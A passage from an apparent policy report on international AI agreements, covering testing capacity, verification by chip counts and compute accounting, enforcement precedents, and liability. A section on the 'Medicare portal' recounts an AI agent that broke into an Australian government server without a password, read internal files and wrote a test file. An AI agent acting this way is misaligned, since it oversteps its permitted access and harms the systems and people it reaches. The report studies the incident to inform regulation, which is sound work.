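| Two national teams | 70 | $14 million | Year 4 | Never | High |
| One regional team | 45 | $9 million | Year 3 | Year 4 | High |
| A's results | 20 | $4 million | Year 2 | Year 2 | Low |

If D hires ten testers a year and loses a quarter of its staff annually, it will never reach a team of 40. It will have 10 testers after one year, 17.5 on average after two and about 23 after three. As the team approaches 40, almost ten people leave each year, nearly as many as D hires. If better pay reduced annual departures to a tenth of the staff, D would reach 40 in the fifth year. Money for salaries may therefore help D more than another training course.

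Separate national teams give each government the most control, but they duplicate 25 posts, and the $14 million a year is close to the whole reported budget of the American testing body. They make the most sense if C and D distrust each other or use very different models.

A regional team costs about a third less and fills its posts sooner. It would be independent of A but not of its own members. C would supply all ten of the first testers, who might test the models C's companies use before those D's hospitals use. The two states could prevent this by taking turns choosing what the team tests. They would also need to know that the team was competent. ICAO now assesses regional aviation bodies, but the scheme is voluntary and the bodies pay for it. ICAO completed its first assessment under the revised rules in October 2024, of a body serving East Africa.

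State A's test results are the cheapest and quickest for State D to obtain, because A already has them. But A chooses the questions, and its government may not want to embarrass a company that earns export income. D could also ask for State B's results on the same model. B competes with A and so has a strong reason to look for faults in A's products, but A's developers may refuse to give a rival government more than ordinary customer access. Neither state's results would cover D's languages unless that state had speakers to do the testing.

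The three arrangements can follow one another. C and D could accept A's results for the first four years, hire their local staff immediately, and build the regional team in the meantime. The treaty should set the date on which reliance on A ends, since C and D might otherwise keep postponing an expense that seems unnecessary while A's results are free. It should also require A to hand over the prompts and the model's answers along with the scores, so new testers in the region can learn from them.

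The treaty also has to settle who is responsible if the regional team approves a dangerous model. In aviation, a state may delegate inspections to a regional body or to another state, but it remains responsible for safety oversight. ICAO adds that the state still needs enough staff of its own to deal with that body and use the information it sends. Under the same rule, D could share its general testing with C but would still need its own 15 people.

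## Checking compliance when only some states can do the checking

If C and D accept A's test results for four years, they have to trust that A ran the tests. Verification, which means checking whether other parties are keeping an agreement, can replace some of that trust. But most verification methods require experts, equipment or intelligence agencies, and A and B have nearly all of them.

A town can check restaurant hygiene by asking each owner to fill in a form, having the owners read one another's forms and ask questions, sending an inspector into the kitchen, or fitting the fridge with a thermometer that reports to the town hall. Each method leaves the owner less room to lie than the one before, but none of them will find a second kitchen that the owner never registered.

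### Reports that other governments read

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994), which governments adopted eight years after the Chernobyl accident, relies on written reports and questions to check compliance. It gives every party the same duties, which include having safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator separate from any body promoting nuclear power, though a party without reactors mainly has to prepare emergency plans in case a neighbour's accident reaches it. Such a party can also ask a neighbour that plans a reactor for enough information to assess the danger itself.

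The convention does not provide for international inspectors. Each party reports on how it has carried out its duties, and the others discuss the report at a review meeting. The parties must hold these meetings at least every three years, and the debates are confidential.

The latest review shows how much work this involves. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), parties sent each other 5,481 written questions and answered all but 235 on time. In April 2026 they met in Vienna for two weeks in groups that included both countries with many nuclear plants and countries with none. The groups made 57 suggestions and listed 164 challenges for individual countries to work on.

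Many of the 98 parties took little part: 13 submitted no report, 11 stayed away from the meeting and 33 asked no written questions. Of those 33, only Mexico operates a nuclear power plant. The other 32 make up about half of the parties without plants, and they asked nothing even though a foreign accident could harm them. They may have lacked experts or had other priorities, and the count doesn't show which. D would probably take just as little part in a review of AI safety.

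States can even dispute who has the right to report. Russia, which occupies Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, tried to report on it under the convention. The UK government (2026) replied that only Ukraine was entitled to do so.

In December 2013, after the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed making the convention stricter by adding a paragraph to Article 18, which covers design and construction. The paragraph would have required new plants to be built with the aim of avoiding long-term contamination outside the site, and owners to apply the same aim when improving existing plants. Two thirds of the parties voting agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The conference, held in February 2015, worked by consensus but could not reach one, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015).

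Diplomats told Reuters that Russia and the United States had opposed the amendment (Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*). Opponents argued that it would stall in national parliaments. One European diplomat said that for some it was "a matter of national sovereignty" (elEconomista's *US Europeans row over postFukushima nuclear safety step*). Cost may also have mattered, because the United States had about 100 reactors, most of them decades old, and so had more to lose than any other country from a duty to improve existing plants.

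The parties adopted a political declaration instead. It keeps the Swiss aim for new plants but asks only for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to old ones. Parties also agreed to cover these principles in their next reports. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, called this a success in *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. That is generous, since Switzerland had asked for a binding duty and got a requirement that every government report on the principles. Still, the reporting requirement took effect at once, while an amendment would have taken years to ratify and bound only the states that ratified it.

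AI rules rely on much weaker reporting than this. Ansari (2026) finds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all depended on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical means of checking them. A peer review would cost little and could start within a year. It would reveal if a state lacked a regulator or a testing law, but it probably wouldn't catch a government that lied well.

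### Inspectors who count nuclear material

The IAEA's safeguards, which serve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, put inspectors inside the buildings. The basic method resembles a shop's stocktaking:

1. The state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it.
2. Operators keep accounts of everything that enters or leaves.
3. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the accounts, and leave seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.
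4. The agency works out how much is missing and whether measurement error could explain it.

The amount missing, called material unaccounted for, is:

opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency assumes that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough to make a bomb. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel may handle eight tonnes a year. If the measurements are off by 1%, 80 kilograms could disappear without showing in the accounts, so the agency cannot rely on accounting alone at such a plant.

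Iraq, which had joined the treaty, exposed a bigger weakness. Inspectors normally went only to agreed points in declared facilities. Before 1991, they visited the declared buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings on the same site and at undeclared plants elsewhere. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to the whole country, and they uncovered the programme within months, with help from a defector and American intelligence.

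The agency then began to take dust samples, which can reveal traces of secret enrichment, and to use information from governments' intelligence services. In 1997 its board approved a stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that adopt it must also declare activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and must let inspectors visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

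The Additional Protocol makes a clear difference to what the IAEA can conclude. The agency reports that 137 states had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them, but in 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. Finding no secret material in a country is not enough for the agency to conclude that there is none.

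States with very little nuclear material can have a lighter arrangement, as D might in an AI agreement. The original version excused them from most reporting and routine inspection. The EU notes that the agency cannot draw any conclusion about states that still use that version. Exempting small states in this way therefore removes the evidence needed to confirm that they are small. D should at least have to declare its computing sites and admit inspectors if someone raises a doubt.

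Inspection depends on access. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021 (Hiroshima for Peace, *Hiroshima Report 2024*, 2024), and military attacks hit several of its nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) told its board that, a year after the attacks, inspectors had not returned to those sites and could not account for 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency could not say whether Iran had diverted it. Other governments did learn that nobody was checking, which a system of national reports would not have revealed.

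### What inspectors could check in AI

Two studies set out how states might do something similar for AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into four questions. Did the developer make the model the way it claims? Are the test results true? Is all the computing at known sites accounted for? Does anyone have hidden sites or chips? *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long each verification method would take to develop. Both studies assume that a rich and determined state is trying to cheat.

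The simplest check is to count chips. Each chip has an identifier, so inspectors can compare a sample with the state's register. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector who picks 300 chips at random from the register and looks for them has a chance of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, of finding at least one missing. A small team can therefore check a large building in a few days.

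Counting chips confirms that they are present but not how they are being used. To check their use, the studies propose compute accounting, which tracks chip-hours much as the IAEA tracks kilograms of nuclear material. The operator lists the jobs its chips ran, inspectors confirm as many as they can, and the unexplained chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden training run.

The size of a state affects how exact these accounts have to be. Suppose every large site in A, B and C has 10,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, and inspectors can explain 96% of the year's chip-hours. The unexplained 4% at each site is about 5×10^24 FLOP.

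| State | Large sites | Unexplained computing in a year | Enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 2.5×10^26 FLOP | Yes, two |
| B | 15 | 7.6×10^25 FLOP | No |
| C | 5 | 2.5×10^25 FLOP | No |

To rule out a single run of that size, A would have to account for all but 1.6% of its chip-hours, and B for all but 5.3%. This assumes A could combine spare hours from many sites, which is difficult but becoming easier.

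Inspectors also need to examine finished models. The main difficulty is proving that the model they test is the one the company sells. Some chips can already run a program in a sealed area where neither the inspector nor the company can read the other's secrets, and this could help show that the two models are the same. The tests themselves are still poor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that any trained expert can check. No comparable method exists for showing in advance that an AI model will do no harm.

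People are another source of evidence. Inspectors can interview engineers separately and compare their answers, and a treaty can protect staff who report a violation. A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might talk. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well this works, because it depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

### How ready the methods are

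The times below are Scher and Thiergart's, except for whistleblowers and interviews, where the judgement is from Baker and colleagues.

| Method | What exists | What is still missing | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Sales and billing records | A shared register and a duty to declare | Under 1 year |
| On-site chip counts | Chip identifiers; arms-control practice | Legal access and trained inspectors | Under 1 year |
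| Joint checks at data-centre gates | Ordinary fences and cameras | Shared control of them | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Secret keys in some chips | Security that a state cannot break | 2–4 years |
| Secure processor fitted beside a chip | Designs | A device that all sides trust | 1–2 years, plus 1 to make and fit |
| Monitoring built into the chip | Some commercial security features | New chips tested against states | 3–5 years |
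| Repeating part of a declared job | Research methods | A computing centre that all sides trust | Years of research |
| Tests of finished models | Safety institutes; sealed computing | Proof of identity and better tests | Basic versions soon |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Protected channels for staff | Little preparation |

These estimates, which Scher and Thiergart published in November 2024, count development time from when somebody pays for the work, so even the shorter periods may not be nearly over. In April 2026, Ansari judged that there were still no working prototypes of chips that count their own operations. He cites an estimate that they will take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough data centres. He also finds that the devices treaties need most are the least mature.

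There has been some progress on parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that passes between a computing centre and the outside world, as evidence for later checks. Finding undeclared computers is outside its scope. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests testing verification methods on exported chips first. For example, an auditor could use a video link to direct someone with a camera through a data centre and confirm that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. This would suit C and D because it needs little travel and no new hardware, but the auditor would still have to know what to ask to see.

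The methods in the table that are quickest to put in place depend more on permission than on technology, since they work only if governments let foreigners into their data centres. A treaty could begin with a register, counts and interviews, and add devices later. In the first year, it should not set limits that can be checked only with the devices.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Even a perfect inspection of 70 declared sites would not show whether there was an undeclared 71st. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare three tasks: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power.

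New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. For instance, only three firms produce the high-speed memory that advanced AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could record each chip as it leaves and track it to its first data centre.

Older chips are hard to locate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them but has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find more. Satellites and power records work well for finding the largest sites but less well for smaller ones, which look more like ordinary buildings.

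Drafters can reduce the number of untracked chips by starting tracking early. Data centres retire chips after some years, so if the parties tracked every new chip from 2027, the untracked stock would shrink and become outdated. But better training methods would let each remaining chip do more, and states would still need another way to find the untracked chips in the meantime.

### Keeping secrets during an inspection

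A government may accept the rules and still refuse to let another state's engineers into its data centres, because they could copy the weights of a leading model. The weights fit on a few disks and could save the other state years of work. *Treaty-Following AI* calls this a trade-off between security and transparency, and treats it as one of the main obstacles to an agreement.

Nuclear inspectors face a smaller version of the problem. The Additional Protocol allows managed access, under which a state may cover equipment or keep inspectors away from commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to settle. Inspectors at an AI facility could likewise count chips and examine cables without logging in to anything.

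Scher and Thiergart favour a method in which an operator would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such a group can answer customers' written questions, but it cannot exchange data quickly enough to join an ordinary large training run. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. The operator would lose some legitimate uses, such as video.

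Checking what a company actually trained requires much more trust. Under one proposal, inspectors would repeat part of a declared training run in a separate centre and check that the result matches. Both sides would have to believe that the centre leaked nothing, and no such centre exists yet.

Monitoring devices raise the same worry, because whoever builds one could hide a way to spy through it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest letting rivals check each other. For example, every signal could pass through two processors, one made by each side, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. C and D could then trust the device without building anything, as long as A and B were not colluding against them.

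### Who can interpret the evidence

In nuclear safeguards, the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at places they offer, so most of the intrusion falls on other states. Under an AI agreement, most of it would fall on the most capable states. In the example, A and B have 65 of the 70 large sites, and D has none. A's government may object that it bears nearly all the burden and risk while D gets the protection. But A would also benefit from inspections of B's sites, because nothing else would make B's restraint credible.

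D has nobody who can judge the evidence. Suppose the agency sends every party the power readings from a site in A. B says they show a secret training run, and A replies that the site was forecasting the weather. D will probably believe whichever state it already trusts. Experts would also disagree, since Ansari found no published study of how often power readings give a false alarm.

National intelligence widens this gap. Baker and colleagues include it among their six methods because a state can use it without anyone's permission, but note that third parties find it hard to check. In early 2003 the United States said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined the documents behind the claim and in March told the Security Council they were not authentic. Most governments on the council could not have established that themselves. An AI agency therefore needs analysts who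 can test what intelligence services give it, as well as inspectors.

The organisation set up to monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty offers a partial remedy. Its worldwide network of stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The organisation sends its members both the raw readings and its own analysis, and it trains their scientists. Under a similar arrangement for AI, D could start by reading the analysis and later check it against the data.

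### Whether China's compliance could be checked

David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, said on Fox News in September 2026 that checking whether China kept an AI commitment would be impossible, unlike with the Soviet Union in the Cold War. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes him as saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify."

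This is largely right as a description of September 2026. The two countries had no shared register of chips, no inspectors in each other's data centres and no trusted monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart themselves say that the vast majority of the methods they review need years of research.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify compliance with many AI agreements, even if they needed to very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored country. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in verification if research makes substantial progress. Neither study proves that verification would work, because nobody has tried these methods against a government determined to cheat.

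The answer also depends on what China has promised. American testers can examine the many Chinese models with published weights without China's permission, as CAISI did with several DeepSeek models in 2025. They can find out whether a model is dangerous, but not whether anyone in China tested it first. Checking limits on training at known sites would require China to admit inspectors. A promise to have no secret sites would be the hardest to check, and most of the evidence on that point supports Sacks. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China, but its count does not show where they are.

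The Soviet comparison also supports his opponents' case. Moscow resisted inspections on its territory for decades, and American officials had good reason to doubt it would ever allow them. Then the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed American inspectors to live beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and check large vehicles as they left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. This shows that a lack of access can be a political decision that later leaders reverse. It does not prove that AI inspections would work, because missiles are easier to recognise than training runs.

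Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media said the United States must first show that safety rules work on its own companies. Most leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers cannot download and inspect them. In that respect, it would be harder for China to check the United States than for the United States to check China.

How much checking A needs depends on how much B could gain by cheating, and B could gain far less by breaking a 30-day testing rule than by breaking a cap on training. Occasional inspections might be enough for the testing rule. Sacks demanded strong verification in response to calls for a slowdown. That demand is reasonable for a slowdown, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a testing rule.

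### Seventy inspections a year

Suppose the four states agree to one inspection a year at each large site. That makes 70 inspections, of which 50 are in A, 15 in B and 5 in C. Of the 270 testers who could do the work, 200 are from A, 60 from B and 10 from C.

If the agreement drew inspectors from each state in proportion to how many testers it has, A would supply 74% of them. Most of the people checking A would then work for A's government, and D would have little reason to believe them.

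The obvious correction is to bar testers from inspecting their own state. The 70 testers from B and C would then have to inspect A's 50 sites, and 60 of those testers are from B. In practice, A and its main rival, B, would inspect each other. The work would also fall unevenly. If an inspection takes four people two weeks, A's sites need 400 person-weeks of work a year, or almost six weeks from every tester in B and C. A's testers could cover all the sites in B and C with less than a week's work each. C would lose more than a tenth of its testers' time, and it already has too few testers.

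A pooled secretariat, whose inspectors work for the agency and not for their governments, changes this. The 70 inspections need 560 weeks of work in total, or 28 weeks each for 20 full-time inspectors. At $200,000 per inspector, they would cost $4 million a year. The agency could hire six inspectors each from A and B and four each from C and D, and still bar them from inspecting their own states.

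| Arrangement | People who may inspect A | Share of them from B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to testers | 270 | 22% |
| Nobody inspects their own state | 70 | 86% |
| Secretariat of 20, same bar | 14 | 43% |

B's nationals would no longer be a majority of those inspecting A, so B could not control the findings alone. A would also have less reason to fear that visits were spying missions. D would have citizens who had seen the evidence and could explain it at home. But D has no testers to send, so the agency would have to train D's four recruits first or hire D's citizens who work abroad. C should be able to fill its places with new graduates and keep its ten testers.

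Working for the agency does not guarantee independence. Inspectors from B may expect to return to government jobs there, and some may report to B's intelligence service. Long contracts and mixed teams would reduce these risks. A will also want the right to refuse particular inspectors, which states already have under IAEA safeguards. Iran used it in 2023 to exclude several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. The AI agreement should limit the number of refusals each year, or A could refuse all 14 inspectors.

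## Responding to breach and withdrawal

Suppose the agency's inspectors report that A let a company release a frontier model without the required 30 days of examination. B, C and D can each file a complaint, with equal legal weight under the agreement. B could back its complaint by barring A's models from its market or by ending its own tests, either of which would matter to A. D has little to threaten A with. A country of about 100,000 people was in a similar position in a trade dispute with the United States.

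### Antigua against the United States

In the 1990s the Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda licensed companies that took bets over the internet, many of them from Americans. US federal law banned this business. But the United States had promised to open its market for "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreigners, probably without gambling in mind, and in 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the ban broke this promise.

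The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in April 2005 that the phrase did cover gambling. It accepted that a government may restrict betting to protect public morals. But the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. The deadline for compliance passed in April 2006, and a second panel found in 2007 that the United States had still not complied.

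The WTO can only let the winner of a dispute withdraw trade benefits from the loser, up to the value of the harm, and cannot impose fines. In its dispute with the United States over remote gambling, Antigua put its harm at $3.44 billion a year, more than twice the size of its economy, by assuming that the United States would otherwise have opened its whole remote gambling market. The United States proposed $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the amount at $21 million a year, because they thought the United States could have complied by opening only horse-race betting.

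Even the $21 million was hard to collect. A tax on American goods would mainly have hurt Antigua's own shoppers, and Antigua pointed out that it bought less than 0.02% of American exports. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights, for example by selling American films without paying their owners. WTO members formally authorised this in January 2013. American officials called it government-authorised piracy and warned that it would scare off investors, and Antigua never carried it out.

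Meanwhile, the United States used a WTO procedure to start removing gambling from its list of open markets. The procedure required it to compensate the members affected, and it reached deals with the European Union, Canada and Japan, but not with Antigua, which had won the case.

Small states sometimes get large ones to comply. In 1997 Costa Rica won a case over American limits on its underwear exports, and the United States let the limits lapse. But the United States gave up little by complying. When the losing state would rather not comply, the strength of a remedy that the injured state must carry out alone depends mostly on the size of the injured state's market.

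Mexico proposed in 2002 that a WTO member that won a dispute be able to sell its right to retaliate to another member, but the members never adopted the proposal. Under a similar rule, if D won a ruling against A, it could sell its right to retaliate to B, which could do A real harm. B would then have a reason to encourage complaints for its own purposes, so the agreement would need to require an independent ruling before any sale. That safeguard can also fail, as it did at the WTO, where the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

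### Lists and ratings that hurt weaker states

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989, writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has about 40 members and cannot impose fines. Three times a year it updates a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous. Banks then examine payments to and from the listed countries more closely, or refuse them.

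*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin and colleagues, 2016) used records of bank payments and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Both studies found declines in incoming money, but countries often join the list when they have other troubles that drive money away, so neither figure measures the effect of listing alone.

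Barbados was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from February 2020 to February 2024. The United States has never been on it, although the task force's 2016 evaluation rated it non-compliant with the rule that authorities must be able to find out who really owns a company. The United States did well in other parts of that evaluation, which is a fair reason for not listing it. But a listing would probably have done it little damage, since few banks can avoid dealing in dollars.

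American aviation safety ratings also rely on the power to exclude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to international standards. If a government fails, its airlines may not add flights to the United States, and American airlines may not sell seats on its airlines' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico had the failing rating from May 2021 to September 2023, and Thailand from December 2015 to April 2025. Because the rating is based on the regulator's performance, it restricts even airlines with excellent safety records. That may be unfair to them, but it gives well-connected airlines a reason to press their governments for reform.

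A public list of states that fail their AI testing duties would probably work the same way. Companies planning data centres would avoid D if it appeared on the list, while A's customers would keep using A's models because they need them.

### What could move a leading state

Buyers overruled the FAA once. An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, the second crash of that model in five months. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after, while the FAA still said it was safe to fly. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after most of the world had. European regulators later examined the aircraft themselves before letting it return. No buyer needed a treaty ruling, and the buyers' decisions cost Boeing more than a fine on the United States would have. However, the airlines had other aircraft to fly, whereas hospitals that depend on one AI model may not have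 a replacement.

The European Union has the strongest legal version of this power over AI. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little record of their use yet.

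A state's power to withdraw a model from its market may matter more than its power to fine. Suppose a company in A gains 5% of its revenue each year by skipping tests and releasing models sooner. A single fine of 3% would not make it stop. Suppose also that it earns 4% of its revenue in C and 3% in D. If only one of these states bars untested models, the company still gains more than it loses by skipping tests. If both bar them, it loses 7% to gain 5%, so it should test. Smaller importers therefore gain a lot by acting together, if they can manage without the model for a while.

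Few of them have given themselves such powers. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have some influence on AI policy but no frontier developer. As of July 2026, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the study lacked the power to act on its results. The 22% figure gives minor and major provisions equal weight, but the finding on evaluation requirements does not depend on this weighting.

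According to the same working paper, a model acquires its capabilities, and much of its tendency to cause harm, during training. A government that hosts the developer can act at that point because it can license and inspect the company. Other governments can usually act only where someone sells or uses the model. Existing bans reflect this, addressing what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities generally have to wait for harm.

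Importers may still influence how models are developed if developers find it cheaper to build one safe model for everyone. Schwab and colleagues report two opposing views on this. The first is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the fuller safety documents, so European law changes little elsewhere. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and building two versions would be expensive. The second view seems more likely to hold for a duty to fix a dangerous capability, and the first for a duty to publish a report.

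President Macron wants to make market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security. RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by the Bridgetown summit in November. Signing alone does not commit those governments to deny anyone market access.

A leading state can also retaliate. In December 2025, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, from entry because of his part in the EU's rules for online platforms. Australia's rules for technology companies have angered Washington too, and a technology policy expert quoted in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) said the American response would affect whether Australia could lead other countries on AI.

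Suppliers also have leverage, though the strongest supplier may be a leading state. In October 2025 China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Three weeks later it suspended them for a year, and the United States suspended a new rule that had extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of Chinese companies. C and D would struggle to do the same unless they controlled something equally hard to replace.

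### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it turned to a statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It made the server follow its instructions without a password, then read internal files and created a small test file on the server.

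| Date, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
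| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after it found the breach, but Australia's systems had missed it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, so many other victims probably also depended on the company to find out.

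The harm was small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public material consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still protested to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and called the incident unacceptable.

Australia had no quick legal remedy. Its law prohibits computer intrusion, but it is less clear who commits the offence when an agent does something its developer did not intend. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Albanese did not directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had broken no law. Australia also could not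 punish the late warning. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both acknowledged that telling the victim had been at their discretion.

Publicity had a little more effect. Kwon flew to Sydney and apologised in person, though Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, notes that Altman stayed away. OpenAI also changed its practice. When it found that an agent had hacked another site, it told the government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Shame may not have been the only reason. TimesLIVE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were partners in some of the country's largest planned data centres, which still needed official approval. OpenAI might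 have apologised less fully to a state where it had no plans to build.

Publicizing a breach also depends on the victim's willingness. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed. He may have wanted time to repair the portal. But governments also have embarrassing failures to hide, so the international agreement should not let the company and the victim alone decide whether to publish.

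In November Albanese's government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It will also consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Parliament will not receive the bill until 2027.

The four states' agreement, as written, would not have helped Australia. It requires tests before a developer releases a model, but this agent was in internal use, so A could have allowed the incident without breaking the rule. The agreement should therefore cover internal systems that can reach the internet, and require A to make its companies warn an affected state within a fixed time. Australian companies must already disclose some intrusions within 72 hours. If a 72-hour limit had applied from 12 August, Australia would have known 26 days sooner.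 The limit would not have helped during the first 54 days, when nobody had noticed the incident.

### A bank in Barbados

In Bridgetown, Mia Mottley supported two remedies that Australia lacked: compensation for a hacked bank and a switch to cut off a company's models. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* quotes her as saying that the right to stop a system has to be a condition of sale.

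A condition of sale protects a country only from the systems it buys. Australia had not bought the agent that entered its portal, so an off switch for purchased systems would not have stopped it. If a similar agent entered the Barbadian bank, the government could block traffic from the company's computers or disconnect the bank, but only the company could stop the agent at its source.

Collecting compensation depends on where the company has assets. A Barbadian court could order the company to pay, but if the company had no office or bank account in Barbados, someone would have to persuade an American court to enforce the judgment. The company could argue that the Barbadian court had no authority over it.

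Under a 1972 space law convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. The Soviet Union was a party to the convention when one of its satellites, carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada in January 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. Canada had to negotiate the payment, but it did not have to prove a mistake in a Soviet court.

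An AI agreement could follow the convention by making A pay first and recover the money from its company later. A would want a cap on this liability and evidence that the agent came from its territory. D would struggle to gather that evidence without the company's records, so the same article should require A to hand them over. For an incident like the Medicare breach, compensation would be small because the agent did little damage, so a penalty for late warning would give the company a better reason to report the incident promptly.

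### Legal ways out

A leading state that loses a complaint may prefer to leave the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies them to AI:

- **Article 54.** A party may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent.
- **Article 56.** If the treaty says nothing about leaving, a party may not leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it.
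- **Article 62.** A party may leave because of a fundamental change that nobody foresaw, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do.

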